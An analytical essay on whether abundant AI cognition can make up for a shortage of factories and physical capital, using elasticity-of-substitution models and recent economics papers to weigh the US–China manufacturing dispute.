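# Can AI make up for missing factories? Intelligence and physical capital in strategic production

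## The question and the economics needed to follow it

Making anything takes both thought and equipment. To produce drones, a factory needs a design, an assembly plan and programs for its machines, as well as the machines themselves, a building and a power supply. Artificial intelligence (AI) is making the thinking cheaper and more plentiful, but how much that helps a country or company short of equipment is disputed. If AI can substitute for missing factories, a lead in AI will become a lead in producing ships, shells, drones and robots. Otherwise, whoever owns the factories will keep the advantage, even against a rival with better software. Economists study the same problem wherever a producer has plenty of one input and little of another, and the few tools they use for it are enough to make the dispute precise.

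### The dispute in 2026

Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, since the United States leads in AI models and China in manufacturing. *When China makes everything*, an Economist leading article from December 2026, argues that America can rely on "brains beating brawn" only if it makes a sudden leap to a superintelligence that improves itself. Its reasons are that Chinese AI models are not far behind American ones, and that China makes more than four in five of the world's humanoid robots and supplies parts that robot makers elsewhere cannot do without.

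Noah Smith (2026), in *Why I'm becoming a China bear*, takes nearly the opposite view. Smith, an economics blogger, thinks China has fitted its whole system to an era of production that AI is ending, and that today's China adapts badly when everything changes. He had already written in March, in *China is quietly looking weaker* (2026), that the rise of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, made China's technological advantage "less defensible". AI is the largest of the three reasons he gives in November for his change of mind. The other two, saturated markets for Chinese goods and the rule of Xi Jinping, do not depend on AI.

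Angela Huyue Zhang (2026), a professor of law, argues in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* that the factories are themselves a source of better AI. China builds more factory capacity than the market needs, which economists usually count as a weakness. In Zhang's account, this surplus makes cars, drones and robots cheap, so they spread quickly, and their use generates the data needed to train AI for the physical world.

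Sources disagree about the size and trend of China's share of the world's manufacturing value added (the value of what factories make, less what they buy in). The Economist puts it at about a third and expects it to rise. Smith puts it at 30 per cent and says that, in dollars, it has drifted down since a peak during the pandemic. Both figures are at least twice America's 15 per cent, so the disagreement does not change the starting point that America has the better AI and China has far more industry.

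### Inputs, and the one that binds

AI cognition is the mental work that AI systems do, such as design, planning, programming and the control of machines. Physical capital is the durable equipment used in production, such as factories, machines, power plants and robots. A robot's body is physical capital, but the program that steers it supplies AI cognition.

Suppose a workshop makes small drones with four rotors. Its one winding machine produces 400 motors a day, enough for 100 drones, while the rest of the workshop could handle 150. The winding machine is the binding input, meaning the input whose shortage limits output now, so adding more of the others raises output little or not at all. Ten more AI systems designing better airframes would not increase the number of drones made each day. A second winding machine would raise output to 150, at which point another input, perhaps the soldering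 line, would become binding. The binding input therefore depends on the workshop and the moment, and it can change within a week.

The price of an input is a poor guide to whether a shortage of it will limit production. When Donald Trump raised tariffs on China in 2025, China cut off supplies of rare-earth magnets, which cost little but are essential to every electric car. Some American production lines stopped, and Trump gave way, as The Economist recounts. Better software on those lines could not have replaced the missing magnets in the short run. Magnets are a material, not physical capital in the strict sense, but a shortage of physical capital can limit production in the same way.

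AI cognition can also be the binding input. A factory whose machines sit idle for lack of a product worth making, or a program good enough to run them, needs cognition more than equipment. Parts of Chinese industry are in something like this position because China has surplus factory capacity, and for them the next improvement in AI is worth more than the next machine. China would therefore gain more from catching up in AI because it has the spare factories whose scarcity in America limits what America gets from its own AI.

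### How easily one input replaces another

The workshop with its single winding machine is an extreme case, in which AI cannot replace the missing machine at all. Usually AI can partly make up for a shortage of machines. It might schedule the winding machine so that it never stands idle, or spot the faults that cause one motor in ten to be scrapped. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If AI cognition becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to machine time, a drone maker whose σ is 0.5 will use 0.5 per cent more AI for every hour of machine time, while one whose σ is 2 will use 2 per cent more.

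Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. We can see why the threshold is 1 from how the drone maker's budget changes when AI gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, the drone maker buys more AI, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so AI's share of the budget falls and the machines' share rises. If σ is above 1, AI's share rises. If σ is exactly 1, the shares stay the same.

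"Complements" is a slightly misleading word for inputs when σ is below 1, because it suggests two things that only work as a pair, like a left and a right shoe. That describes σ at zero. At 0.5 or 0.8, a producer can still replace some machine time with AI, though each further replacement is harder. The popular form of the complements view leaves out this range. According to its summary, *The Robots Are Here*, an interview on robotics that Schneider published in mid-2026, explains "why you can't AI your way out of a hardware problem". That claim is exactly true at zero and becomes less true as σ rises. Weak-link models, in which one necessary task done badly holds back the whole product, belong near the low end.

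### A worked example

The standard formula for all this is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. With output Y, intelligence I (the quantity of AI cognition) and physical capital P, and with equal weight on the two inputs, it reads

Y = (½I^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the average, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ. The value of ρ determines the kind of average. As σ approaches 0, the formula returns the smaller of the two inputs, as in the workshop with one winding machine. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit is the square root of I times P. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is the harmonic mean, the same average that gives the speed of a round trip. Someone who walks to a town and flies back cannot average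 more than twice walking speed, however fast the flight, because the walk out still takes the same time. Likewise, on the complements view, adding intelligence while physical capital stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit.

Now keep P at 1 and raise I from 1 to 100, as if a country's AI grew a hundredfold while it built no new plant.

| σ | Output at I = 1 | At I = 10 | At I = 100 | Ceiling with endless I |
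|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

The ceilings follow from the formula. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, and output approaches P multiplied by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The exponent is 1 at σ = 0.5, 1.5 at 0.6 and 9 at 0.9. When σ is above 1, I^ρ keeps growing with I, so output rises without limit, although fixed factories slow its growth.

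Whether σ is above or below 1 determines whether output has a ceiling in the distant limit, but for nearer forecasts the size of σ matters at least as much. The inputs are gross complements at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.9, yet a hundredfold rise in intelligence doubles output at 0.5 and multiplies it by 7.5 at 0.9. Output at 0.9 cannot exceed 512 times its original level, but that ceiling is of little practical interest, since reaching even half of it would take about seven billion times the original intelligence. At σ = 1.1 there is no ceiling, and the hundredfold rise multiplies output by 12.7, which is noticeably more than at 0.9 but not radically different.

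The same arithmetic helps show how much more the best AI is worth than merely decent AI. In *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, McGee contrasts an American "moon shot" at superintelligence with China's practice of using "good enough" AI in factories and logistics that are already strong. Raising I from 10 to 100 adds about 9 per cent to output at σ = 0.5, which makes the moon shot look like a poor investment, but it multiplies output by seven at σ = 2.

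When intelligence has reached 100 and physical capital is still 1, which input is more worth adding depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, doubling intelligence raises output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling physical capital raises it to 3.92, so physical capital is very nearly a binding constraint in the strict sense. At σ = 2, doubling intelligence raises output from 30.25 to about 57, while doubling physical capital raises it only to about 33.

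The ceilings depend on the assumption that the two inputs have equal weights, which means roughly that each accounts for half of costs at the start. If physical capital accounted for nine-tenths, unlimited intelligence at σ = 0.5 would raise output by only 11 per cent; if physical capital accounted for one-tenth, output could rise tenfold. There is also no agreed unit for I, and the formula does not distinguish between a hundred times as many copies of today's AI and a single system of much higher quality.

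Even so, it is good enough to test whether the positions in the dispute are consistent. The Economist argues that factories win unless a country makes the leap to superintelligence. The two countries' manufacturing shares, 15 for America and 33 for China, can serve as a crude stand-in for physical capital. If China has AI in proportion, its output is also 33. At σ = 0.5, America's output cannot exceed 30 even with unlimited intelligence, so it never catches up with China. At σ = 0.6, America needs about six times China's intelligence to match its output, and at σ = 1 it needs 2.2 times. These numbers are not a forecast, partly because the shares are based on value added, which measures output rather than equipment. But anyone who accepts The Economist's exception has to believe either that σ is not very low or that a superintelligence would also find a way to enlarge the factories.

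Suppose instead that China's models stay close to America's and both countries have abundant AI. If σ is below 1, the ratio of their outputs approaches the ratio of their physical capital, 2.2 to 1 in China's favour. If σ is above 1, the gap closes as AI grows, because factories account for a shrinking share of output. Smith's expectation fits better with σ above 1, but his reason, that China copes badly with upheaval, concerns institutions and would need different evidence.

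Zhang's argument does not fit the formula as it stands, because the formula treats I and P as separate quantities and she thinks that P produces I. Her best example is the car. More than 60 per cent of the electric cars sold in China have features that partly automate driving, and every assisted mile yields data on what the sensors detected and what the driver did. Chinese factories also install around 280,000 industrial robots a year, about half the world's total. If she is right, a country rich in physical capital gets some of its intelligence as a by-product, which helps it at any value of σ. The mechanism is plausible for driving and robot control but harder to see for chip design or supply-chain planning. Zhang also grants that the United States leads in the most advanced models, a lead it gained without China's stock of machines.

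### What the evidence has to settle

The question is how large σ is for AI cognition and physical capital. There are not yet decades of data on the price and quantity of AI used in manufacturing, so most of the evidence has to come from older pairs, such as labour and machines, and it is debatable how well that evidence applies to AI. The table shows how precise an estimate would have to be. A range of 0.5 to 0.9 would establish that a ceiling exists but little else.

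The value of σ may depend on how long engineers have to change a design. The drone workshop cannot replace its winding machine in an afternoon, but within a year its engineers may redesign the motor to need half the winding, so that the same machine supplies twice as many drones. AI cognition includes this kind of design work, and a measurement taken over a week would miss its effect. The value of σ also depends on how output is measured. The Economist expects American drones to be smarter than Chinese ones, and if a smarter drone hits its target twice as often, an army needs half as many. AI has then replaced a good deal of physical capital if output is measured in targets hit, but none if it is measured in drones.

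Every ceiling in the table assumes that the physical input, P, stays fixed at 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is, so a country that can add factories as fast as it adds intelligence never meets the ceiling, and AI that helped to build factories would raise it. The limit therefore depends on how quickly the stock of physical capital can grow. Artillery shells are simple to make, yet Russia has held the advantage in them for years of the war in Ukraine, which The Economist attributes partly to the time it takes to raise production. Pooling existing capacity is quicker than building more, and The Economist's leader article proposes that America and its European and Asian allies combine their industries, which together can still out-manufacture China. Smith doubts the Chinese system but concedes that in a long war like the Second World War, the dominant manufacturer might win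 automatically.

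## Models in which the scarcest input caps output

Economists have built several models in which plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. The scarce input is the quality of a single step in the earliest model and human labour in most of the recent ones. Only a model from 2025 directly contrasts intelligence with physical inputs.

### Steps that multiply

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly inspired the O-ring model of production, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, quotes Stanford growth economist Charles Jones's account from that journal. Challenger launched in record cold, the rubber O-rings that sealed its joints turned brittle and leaked, and the shuttle exploded,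 regardless of how good its other parts were.

Kremer assigns each step in making a product a quality between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that survives the step, and multiplies the qualities together. Suppose a drone takes ten steps, and a workshop does nine of them at 0.9 but the tenth, soldering, at 0.5. The finished drone is worth about 0.19 of a perfect one. If AI perfects the other nine steps, the drone's value rises to 0.5 and cannot go higher until the soldering improves.

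The steps here behave like inputs with a σ of exactly 1, not a low σ, because a 1 per cent improvement in any step, good or bad, raises output by 1 per cent. The CES formula has no ceiling at that value. Kremer's model has one because a step cannot be better than perfect. In this example, perfecting the nine good steps multiplies output by 2.6, which is more than the doubling from perfecting the soldering.

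Equipment is a separate factor in Kremer's formula, and more of it raises output at any level of quality. The model therefore limits how much a given plant can gain from better work. AI that perfected all ten steps would raise the workshop's output about fivefold, and any further gain would require more equipment or a different product.

Jones's 2011 weak-link model also has a ceiling on output, although its inputs have no maximum quality. The ceiling arises solely because the inputs combine through a CES formula with σ below 1. With ten equally weighted inputs, making nine of them unlimited raises output at most tenfold when σ is 0.5, and 2.7 times when σ is 0.3. Jones wanted to explain why poor countries are so poor, and his model also includes industries buying from one another. A bad electricity supply holds back the makers of machinery, including the machinery that power stations need,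 so one weak industry can reduce output across the whole economy, including its own.

### Bottlenecks and machines spread thin

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), where they called the weak links bottlenecks. They concluded that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential yet hard to improve. With σ below 1, spending shifts from tasks that have become cheap to those that have not improved, so further progress in the cheap ones matters less. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, is why a century of rapid progress in farming now adds little to growth in rich countries. They also found that growth could escape this constraint and explode if AI automated every task, including research.

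*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also describes an effect called capital depletion, which matters for a country short of machines. Automating more tasks without adding machines leaves less machine time for each automated task. In a plant with equal amounts of machine time and labour, equally productive, and σ at 0.5, output is highest when machines do half the tasks. If the manager gives machines 80 per cent of the tasks without buying more of them, output falls by about a quarter. No sensible manager would go that far, because machine time would become too expensive first. But the effect still means that AI able to automate more tasks is worth less to an economy that cannot add machines for it to run.

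### The American record since 1950

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, have gone furthest in fitting such a model to data. They treat the economy as a large set of essential tasks. Within a task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, they set σ at 0.3, which is below 1, so one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, a combine harvester can fully replace people at threshing, but no amount of threshing can replace planting.

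They have two reasons for choosing 0.3. The first is that most estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1, and in their model σ between tasks has to be lower still, because firms can also respond to prices by moving tasks from people to machines. The second is the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing replaced other inputs easily, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. This evidence is useful because computing is the closest thing to AI cognition in the historical statistics. The rise in the 1990s is harder to explain this way, because prices were falling then too. In the model, it would mean that firms were giving computers new tasks faster than the tasks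 computers already did were getting cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti use this structure to account for the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more capital and labour do not explain. A firm switches a task from people to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. TFP growth is then a baseline, which includes how fast people get better at their tasks, plus capital's share of income times the difference between how fast machines and people improve. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is −0.1 per cent a year, capital's share averages 0.35 and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give the official figure of 1.2 per cent a year.

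Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving at the same speed but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth. Machines would have become much better at the third of tasks they already did, and those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing. The remaining tasks would have improved only as fast as the people doing them. If Jones and Tonetti are right, nearly all the benefit came from extending machines to new tasks, and improving them at a fixed set of tasks does very little.

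The weak point in Jones and Tonetti's paper is how they measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry (for cars, these might include engine assembly and fitting windscreens) and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in successive decades. On average, the answers put the share of tasks done by machines in private business at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in the January version of the paper they joked that it was the key weak link in their own results. If the true rate of automation was half what the chatbot reported, the machines' estimated lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main finding about the past more or less disappears. The choice of σ matters less, though it changes the estimate of lost growth from 87 per cent to 57 per cent if σ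 is 0.1, and to 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell.

A restriction in the chatbot's instructions matters more for the question of missing factories. Every task on the list had to be one that people could in principle do by hand, such as planting seed. That is reasonable for a history of automation, but it excludes work such as etching a modern chip, which no number of people could do by hand. As a result, production in the model never stops for lack of a machine. The scarce input in Jones and Tonetti's economy is always human labour, and "capital" includes both the robot arm and the software that steers it.

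### Two simulated futures

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, the resulting ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run this loop at two speeds.

In the slow case, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business. Growth in income per person rises slowly from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been with constant growth. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks will always need people.

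Long-run growth depends on whether machines can ever do those last tasks. If they can never do 5 per cent of tasks, an unlimited supply of the other 95 per cent multiplies output by 3.6 at σ = 0.3, and after that the economy grows only as fast as people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow case, though, people could not tell from the next 75 years of growth figures which outcome to expect.

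Infinite income is a result of the model's equations, which include no land, ore or energy and assume that saving a fifth of output is enough to supply every machine. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so even an economy with no human weak links would still have others. The fast case is best read as an estimate of the date by which labour stops limiting output.

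A simpler calculation in the same paper is closer to our question because it holds everything except cognition fixed. Labour receives about two-thirds of American income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for mental work that an AI could do from a computer. If AI did all of that work in unlimited quantity and nothing else changed, output would rise by 18 per cent at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and it would more than triple at σ = 0.75. In his journal article, Jones gives a very similar figure, 19 per cent, for AI replacing half of all inputs. The same formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, so the two results are similar only because the lower σ offsets the larger share.

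The estimates have changed with each draft. The January version had no fast case in its headline results and put output 19 per cent above trend by 2060, compared with 13 per cent in the March version. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford on 1 May, Jones (2026) showed growth in the fast case reaching 13 per cent, up from 9.6 per cent in the March draft, while the slow case barely changed. He and Tonetti issued another version of the paper that month. The reason for the delay has not changed. Jones writes in the abstract of an article with the same title as the talk that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late.

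### Objections to the weak-link forecasts

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) responds to the January draft. He thinks its accounting of past growth is sound but doubts that we can learn much about AI from the model, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every kind of machine in a fixed pattern. Coey expects researchers to aim at the bottlenecks instead, because removing one would be very profitable.

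The best answer to Coey's objection is that firms have always had reason to automate their most expensive tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms start with tasks where labour costs are above average. The measured rate of automation since 1950, 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, already reflects that incentive. Coey's objection therefore also requires AI to make research itself easier to direct. He claims that it does, on evidence he describes as anecdotal but accumulating. The fast case in Jones and Tonetti's March draft partly accommodates his objection by dropping the assumption that AI will resemble the average machine of the past.

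Coey also proposes adding digital workers, AI systems that do a task outright and whose numbers grow with investment in AI. They would relieve the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of the human workforce, but only for tasks that need no body. A digital worker can take over the scheduling of a shipyard, but its productivity at welding is zero until someone builds it a robot. Coey also complains that the model leaves out AI improving itself. Self-improvement could bring unlimited cognition sooner, but the calculation above already assumes unlimited cognition and gives a gain of 18 per cent. A much larger gain would require a higher σ, or AI whose ideas also improve the physical tasks.

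The blog Bayesian Investor made that last claim in July 2026, arguing against a later version of the paper in which σ is 0.2. The blogger expects general-purpose robots, machines that software can direct to do many physical tasks, to work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Growth would then reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fast case. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, so the debate should be about when such robots will be available.

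Jones and Tonetti could accept most of this, because growth also explodes in their own model once machines can do every task. They disagree with the blog about when this will happen, and the blog's case for its dates is thin. It rests mainly on measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete on a computer, and on the author's claim that the same trend will hold for physical work. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample. One won a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later self-driving cars are still spreading slowly.

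The claim that σ stops mattering holds for the σ between machines and people, since people would no longer be essential, but not in general. Robots are physical capital that somebody has to build and power, and the blog's author expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030. If energy is essential and slow to expand, the σ between energy and everything else sets the ceiling on output, just as the σ between tasks did before. So the objection, if correct, removes the human weak links but leaves the physical ones, which is a problem for a country that hopes to do without factories.

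### Separate sectors for thinking and for physical work

Konrad Kording, who works on neuroscience and AI, and the economist Ioana Marinescu built the model most relevant to the dispute over AI and factories in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They criticize economists for treating AI as another kind of capital, even though the stock of AI grows at the speed of computing and the stock of machines does not.

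They therefore split the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector uses AI and people to do everything that can be done remotely. The physical sector uses physical capital and people to do everything that needs a body or a place, including surgery and classroom teaching, despite the thought they require. Each sector combines its own capital with labour, and a CES formula combines the two sectors' outputs into total output. Economists call this a nested CES because one CES formula is inside another. The nesting lets AI replace people easily at remote work while robots replace them only with difficulty at physical work. Jones and Tonetti's model, which has a single set of tasks, does not have this difference.

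Kording and Marinescu assume that σ between the two sectors is below 1. They reason that people make things by physical means, and intelligence can at best make them maximally efficient at it. A smarter controller in a car plant raises the number of cars per hour and cuts scrap, until it reaches the limits set by the machines, safety rules and the slowest station on the line. They call this shrinking return to more intelligence when physical inputs stay fixed "intelligence saturation".

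In one simulation, the stock of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise while AI takes over the intelligence sector, then level off some time after it has replaced the last worker there, however fast AI keeps growing. If the two sectors' outputs are substitutes rather than complements, wages and output can keep rising without limit, even with physical production fixed. In the simple two-input formula with equal weights, six-month doubling brings output within 2 per cent of its ceiling in three years at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.7, output reaches 3.5 after three years, still well short of its limit of about 5.

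The people whom AI displaces from remote work can move into physical work, where they partly substitute for missing machines. Suppose half the workforce starts in each sector, so that fully automating remote work doubles the number of people in the physical sector. If workers and machines there also combine at σ = 0.5 with equal weights, physical output rises by a third, and so does the ceiling on total output. For a country short of shipyard workers, this might help more than any improvement in ship design. The gain happens only once, though. Kording and Marinescu recommend investing in physical capital while workers are moving into the sector, because it makes them more productive and supports their wages.

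Nobody has measured σ between physical and intelligence work, on which these results depend. Kording and Marinescu instead use an estimate of σ between capital and labour in American manufacturing. They acknowledge this and offer an online tool for trying other values. But capital and labour don't correspond to physical and intelligence work. A machinist does both kinds of work, and a modern lathe comes with its own software, so an estimate of how readily factories replace machinists with lathes doesn't separate the two. The true σ between AI and physical capital might be lower, since software cannot hold a piece of metal, or higher, since better designs may need less metal. The estimate also comes from a period when the ratio of capital to labour changed slowly, whereas a stock of AI that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years.

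The other support they offer for saturation is also indirect. They cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, that extra researchers yield smaller and smaller advances, and that computers added only moderately to growth. The computer evidence is relevant, for the reasons Jones and Tonetti give. The IQ findings compare people within an existing economy, so they are weak evidence of what a million additional engineers could do for a country with too few factories.

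Barnett's 2025 attempt to estimate a similar σ shows how uncertain the number is. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, he classed about 34 per cent of tasks as doable remotely and used the sudden move to remote work during the Covid pandemic to infer how well remote tasks can replace those done in person. His values run from 0.5 to 10. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise by between 1.5 and 3 times at the low end and 300 times at the high end. The pandemic is also an odd test for our purposes because it did not show whether better thinking at home could replace a closed assembly line, only how easily firms could put meetings online.

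In Kording and Marinescu's model, intelligence combines with physical production to make final output, but it is not an input to physical production itself. The model therefore leaves out ways that AI could raise the physical sector's own capacity, such as redesigning a motor to need half the winding or cutting the time to build a new plant from four years to two. Kording and Marinescu come closest to this when they note that, in the long run, technical progress might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones and so raise σ.

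## How intelligence could stand in for factories, labour and materials

People who expect AI to make up for missing factories are usually thinking of effects that Kording and Marinescu's model leaves out. They expect AI to get more output from the factories and equipment a country already has, to enable untrained people to do skilled work, and to find designs, processes and materials that require less of the scarce inputs.

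### Running existing plant harder

The quickest gain requires no new equipment. American manufacturers ran at 75.8 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Capacity Utilization* (2026), so using all of it would raise output by about 32 per cent. The potential gain is larger still, because the Board defines capacity as what a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule. If the drone workshop normally runs its winding machine for one eight-hour shift, the workshop may count as fully used even though the machine is idle for two-thirds of the day. Running three shifts would triple the supply of motors without a second machine.

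AI could help by planning shifts, predicting breakdowns and letting fewer people watch the machines at night. It cannot do much for a plant that is idle because nobody is ordering its products, although a government at war can place orders itself. The US Census Bureau already asks plants about their hours, shifts and reasons for running below capacity, and the Defense Logistics Agency uses the answers to judge how well industry could meet demand in an emergency, according to the Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*.

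Existing factories can also switch products. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that car makers could turn to making robots. They produce over 60 million cars a year, which he reckons weigh as much as a billion human-sized robots. Comparing by weight makes the conversion look easier than it would be. A press that stamps door panels cannot cut the gears for a robot's wrist, so a converted factory would keep its building, power supply and workforce but need many new tools.

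### Untrained workers under AI direction

Robot hands are expensive and scarce, but billions of people have hands already. Shulman therefore imagines an untrained worker wearing a smartphone on a headset. The AI sees and hears what the worker does and talks them through each movement, more skilfully than any human coach. Even factory workers, he says, spend much of their paid time looking at things and deciding what to do, and AI could do that for them. He guesses that output per worker could rise fivefold or tenfold, "on a naive view" that ignores the delay in building new tools for all these workers.

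Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar break a similar guess into parts in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AI-directed human labour is the first of their three stages of industrial growth, because it needs better AI but no better robots. They estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply factors of about 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for more manual workers, then round the result down from 12.

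The figure for better workers comes mainly from studies of people doing the same job in the same firm. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times the average output. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate to three standard deviations, which about one worker in 740 reaches, and get 1.6 times; another study gives 1.9. To double output per worker, AI would therefore have to make everyone slightly better than the best worker in a fairly large factory. AI giving instructions through a headset could pass on that worker's methods but not their strength or dexterity, and the estimate does not separate the gains from methods from the gains from physical ability.

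For organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use studies of how much productivity varies between firms. A firm that improved by two standard deviations would become 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. This factor has the most data behind it, but the data are hard to interpret. A firm may be ahead because it has newer machines, charges higher prices or employs better workers, and the doubling for better workers already includes part of that last advantage. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for the difference in machines by using two standard deviations here instead of three.

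They cite no study for the second doubling, which would come from people leaving mental work for manual work. The number of manual workers could plausibly double in a country where about half the workforce does mental work. But the people who switch would also need equipment and a place to work, such as a welding set and space in a shipyard.

Multiplying the three factors together assumes that machine capacity grows in step with labour. If the stock of machines stays fixed, and workers and machines combine at σ = 0.5 with equal weights, as in the earlier example of displaced office workers, then twice as many workers, each twice as good, raise output to only 1.6 times its present level. If better organisation also triples what both workers and machines can do, output reaches 4.8 times its present level. If it triples only what workers can do, output reaches 1.8 times. So even if we accept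 all three factors, a country that cannot add machines might get two to five times its present output, and it would need correspondingly more steel, parts and power.

A fivefold gain would still be enormous, and if only America enjoyed it, America would more than close its manufacturing gap with China. But other countries would probably benefit too, since coaching a welder probably does not require the most advanced model. Those with more factories would gain more from the same multiple. Davidson seems aware of this. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race for industrial dominance.

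### Redesigning the product

A better design can reduce the machine time and material that each unit needs. Suppose a plant has 100 machine-days and 1,000 kg of material a month, and each unit takes one machine-day and 10 kg. The plant makes 100 units and uses up both inputs. An AI then finds a design that takes half a machine-day and 8 kg per unit. The machines could now make 200 units, but there is only enough material for 125, so the machines stand idle for more than a third of the month.

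The redesign has raised output by a quarter with no new equipment, so thought has substituted for machines and material. It has also changed the input that limits output, which is now material. Adding a machine would not raise output, but another 80 kg of material would yield ten more units.

Suppose the AI also finds a design that saves more material but takes longer to make.

| Design | Machine-days per unit | Material per unit | Output if the plant makes only this design |
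|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 kg | 100 |
| Time-saving | 0.5 | 8 kg | 125 |
| Material-saving | 1 | 6 kg | 100 |

On its own, the material-saving design yields no more than the original. But if the plant makes 80 units of the time-saving design and 60 of the material-saving one, it uses exactly 100 machine-days and 1,000 kg of material and produces 140 units. Extra machine time now raises output again, by 0.4 of a unit per machine-day. Each design needs fixed amounts of machine time and material per unit, but a plant with both can trade one against the other by changing how much of each design it makes.

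### New processes and other materials

AI might also invent a new way to make the same product, such as printing a part in one piece where a factory now machines and joins five. The best-known argument that more intelligence would greatly speed up invention is about biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, claims that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

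His reasons are that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that many of the projects were cheap, and that the discoveries often could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general, so the missing input was clearly the idea. Manufacturing is not among the five fields Amodei analyses, and it is less favourable to his argument because a new method of making steel still requires a furnace.

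A country short of a material can look for a substitute. Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have always used less, switched to something else or mined more. They add that the human body consists mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so a capable physical worker need not contain anything rare. This is a fair point about long-run limits, but it does not help much with a sudden shortage. The world economy can grow for decades while one country's car plants stop for a month for lack of magnets. Engineers can build motors without rare-earth magnets, but these motors are usually heavier for the same power, which reduces a drone's range or payload.

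Nanotechnology is the extreme case, and Davidson and Hadshar make it their third stage. In the stage before it, robots would build more robots, perhaps doubling in number within a year or a few years. Machines on the scale of atoms would then assemble almost any structure that physics allows. Smaller things are quicker to build. Some bacteria double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains, double in days. These organisms show that fast self-copying is possible, but not that self-copying machines could manufacture goods such as gearboxes. If an AI could design atomic-scale machines early, a country might hardly need an industrial base to start from. But Davidson and Hadshar expect some technologies to wait until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments, and nanotechnology could easily be one of them.

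### Why σ is higher in the long run

The plant with three designs illustrates what economists call the choice of technique, in which a producer chooses among designs or processes that each need a different mix of machines, materials and labour. This choice helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute. With a single technique, the scarcer input caps output, as in the weak-link models. But research adds techniques, and the more a producer has to choose from, the more easily it can make do with the inputs it has.

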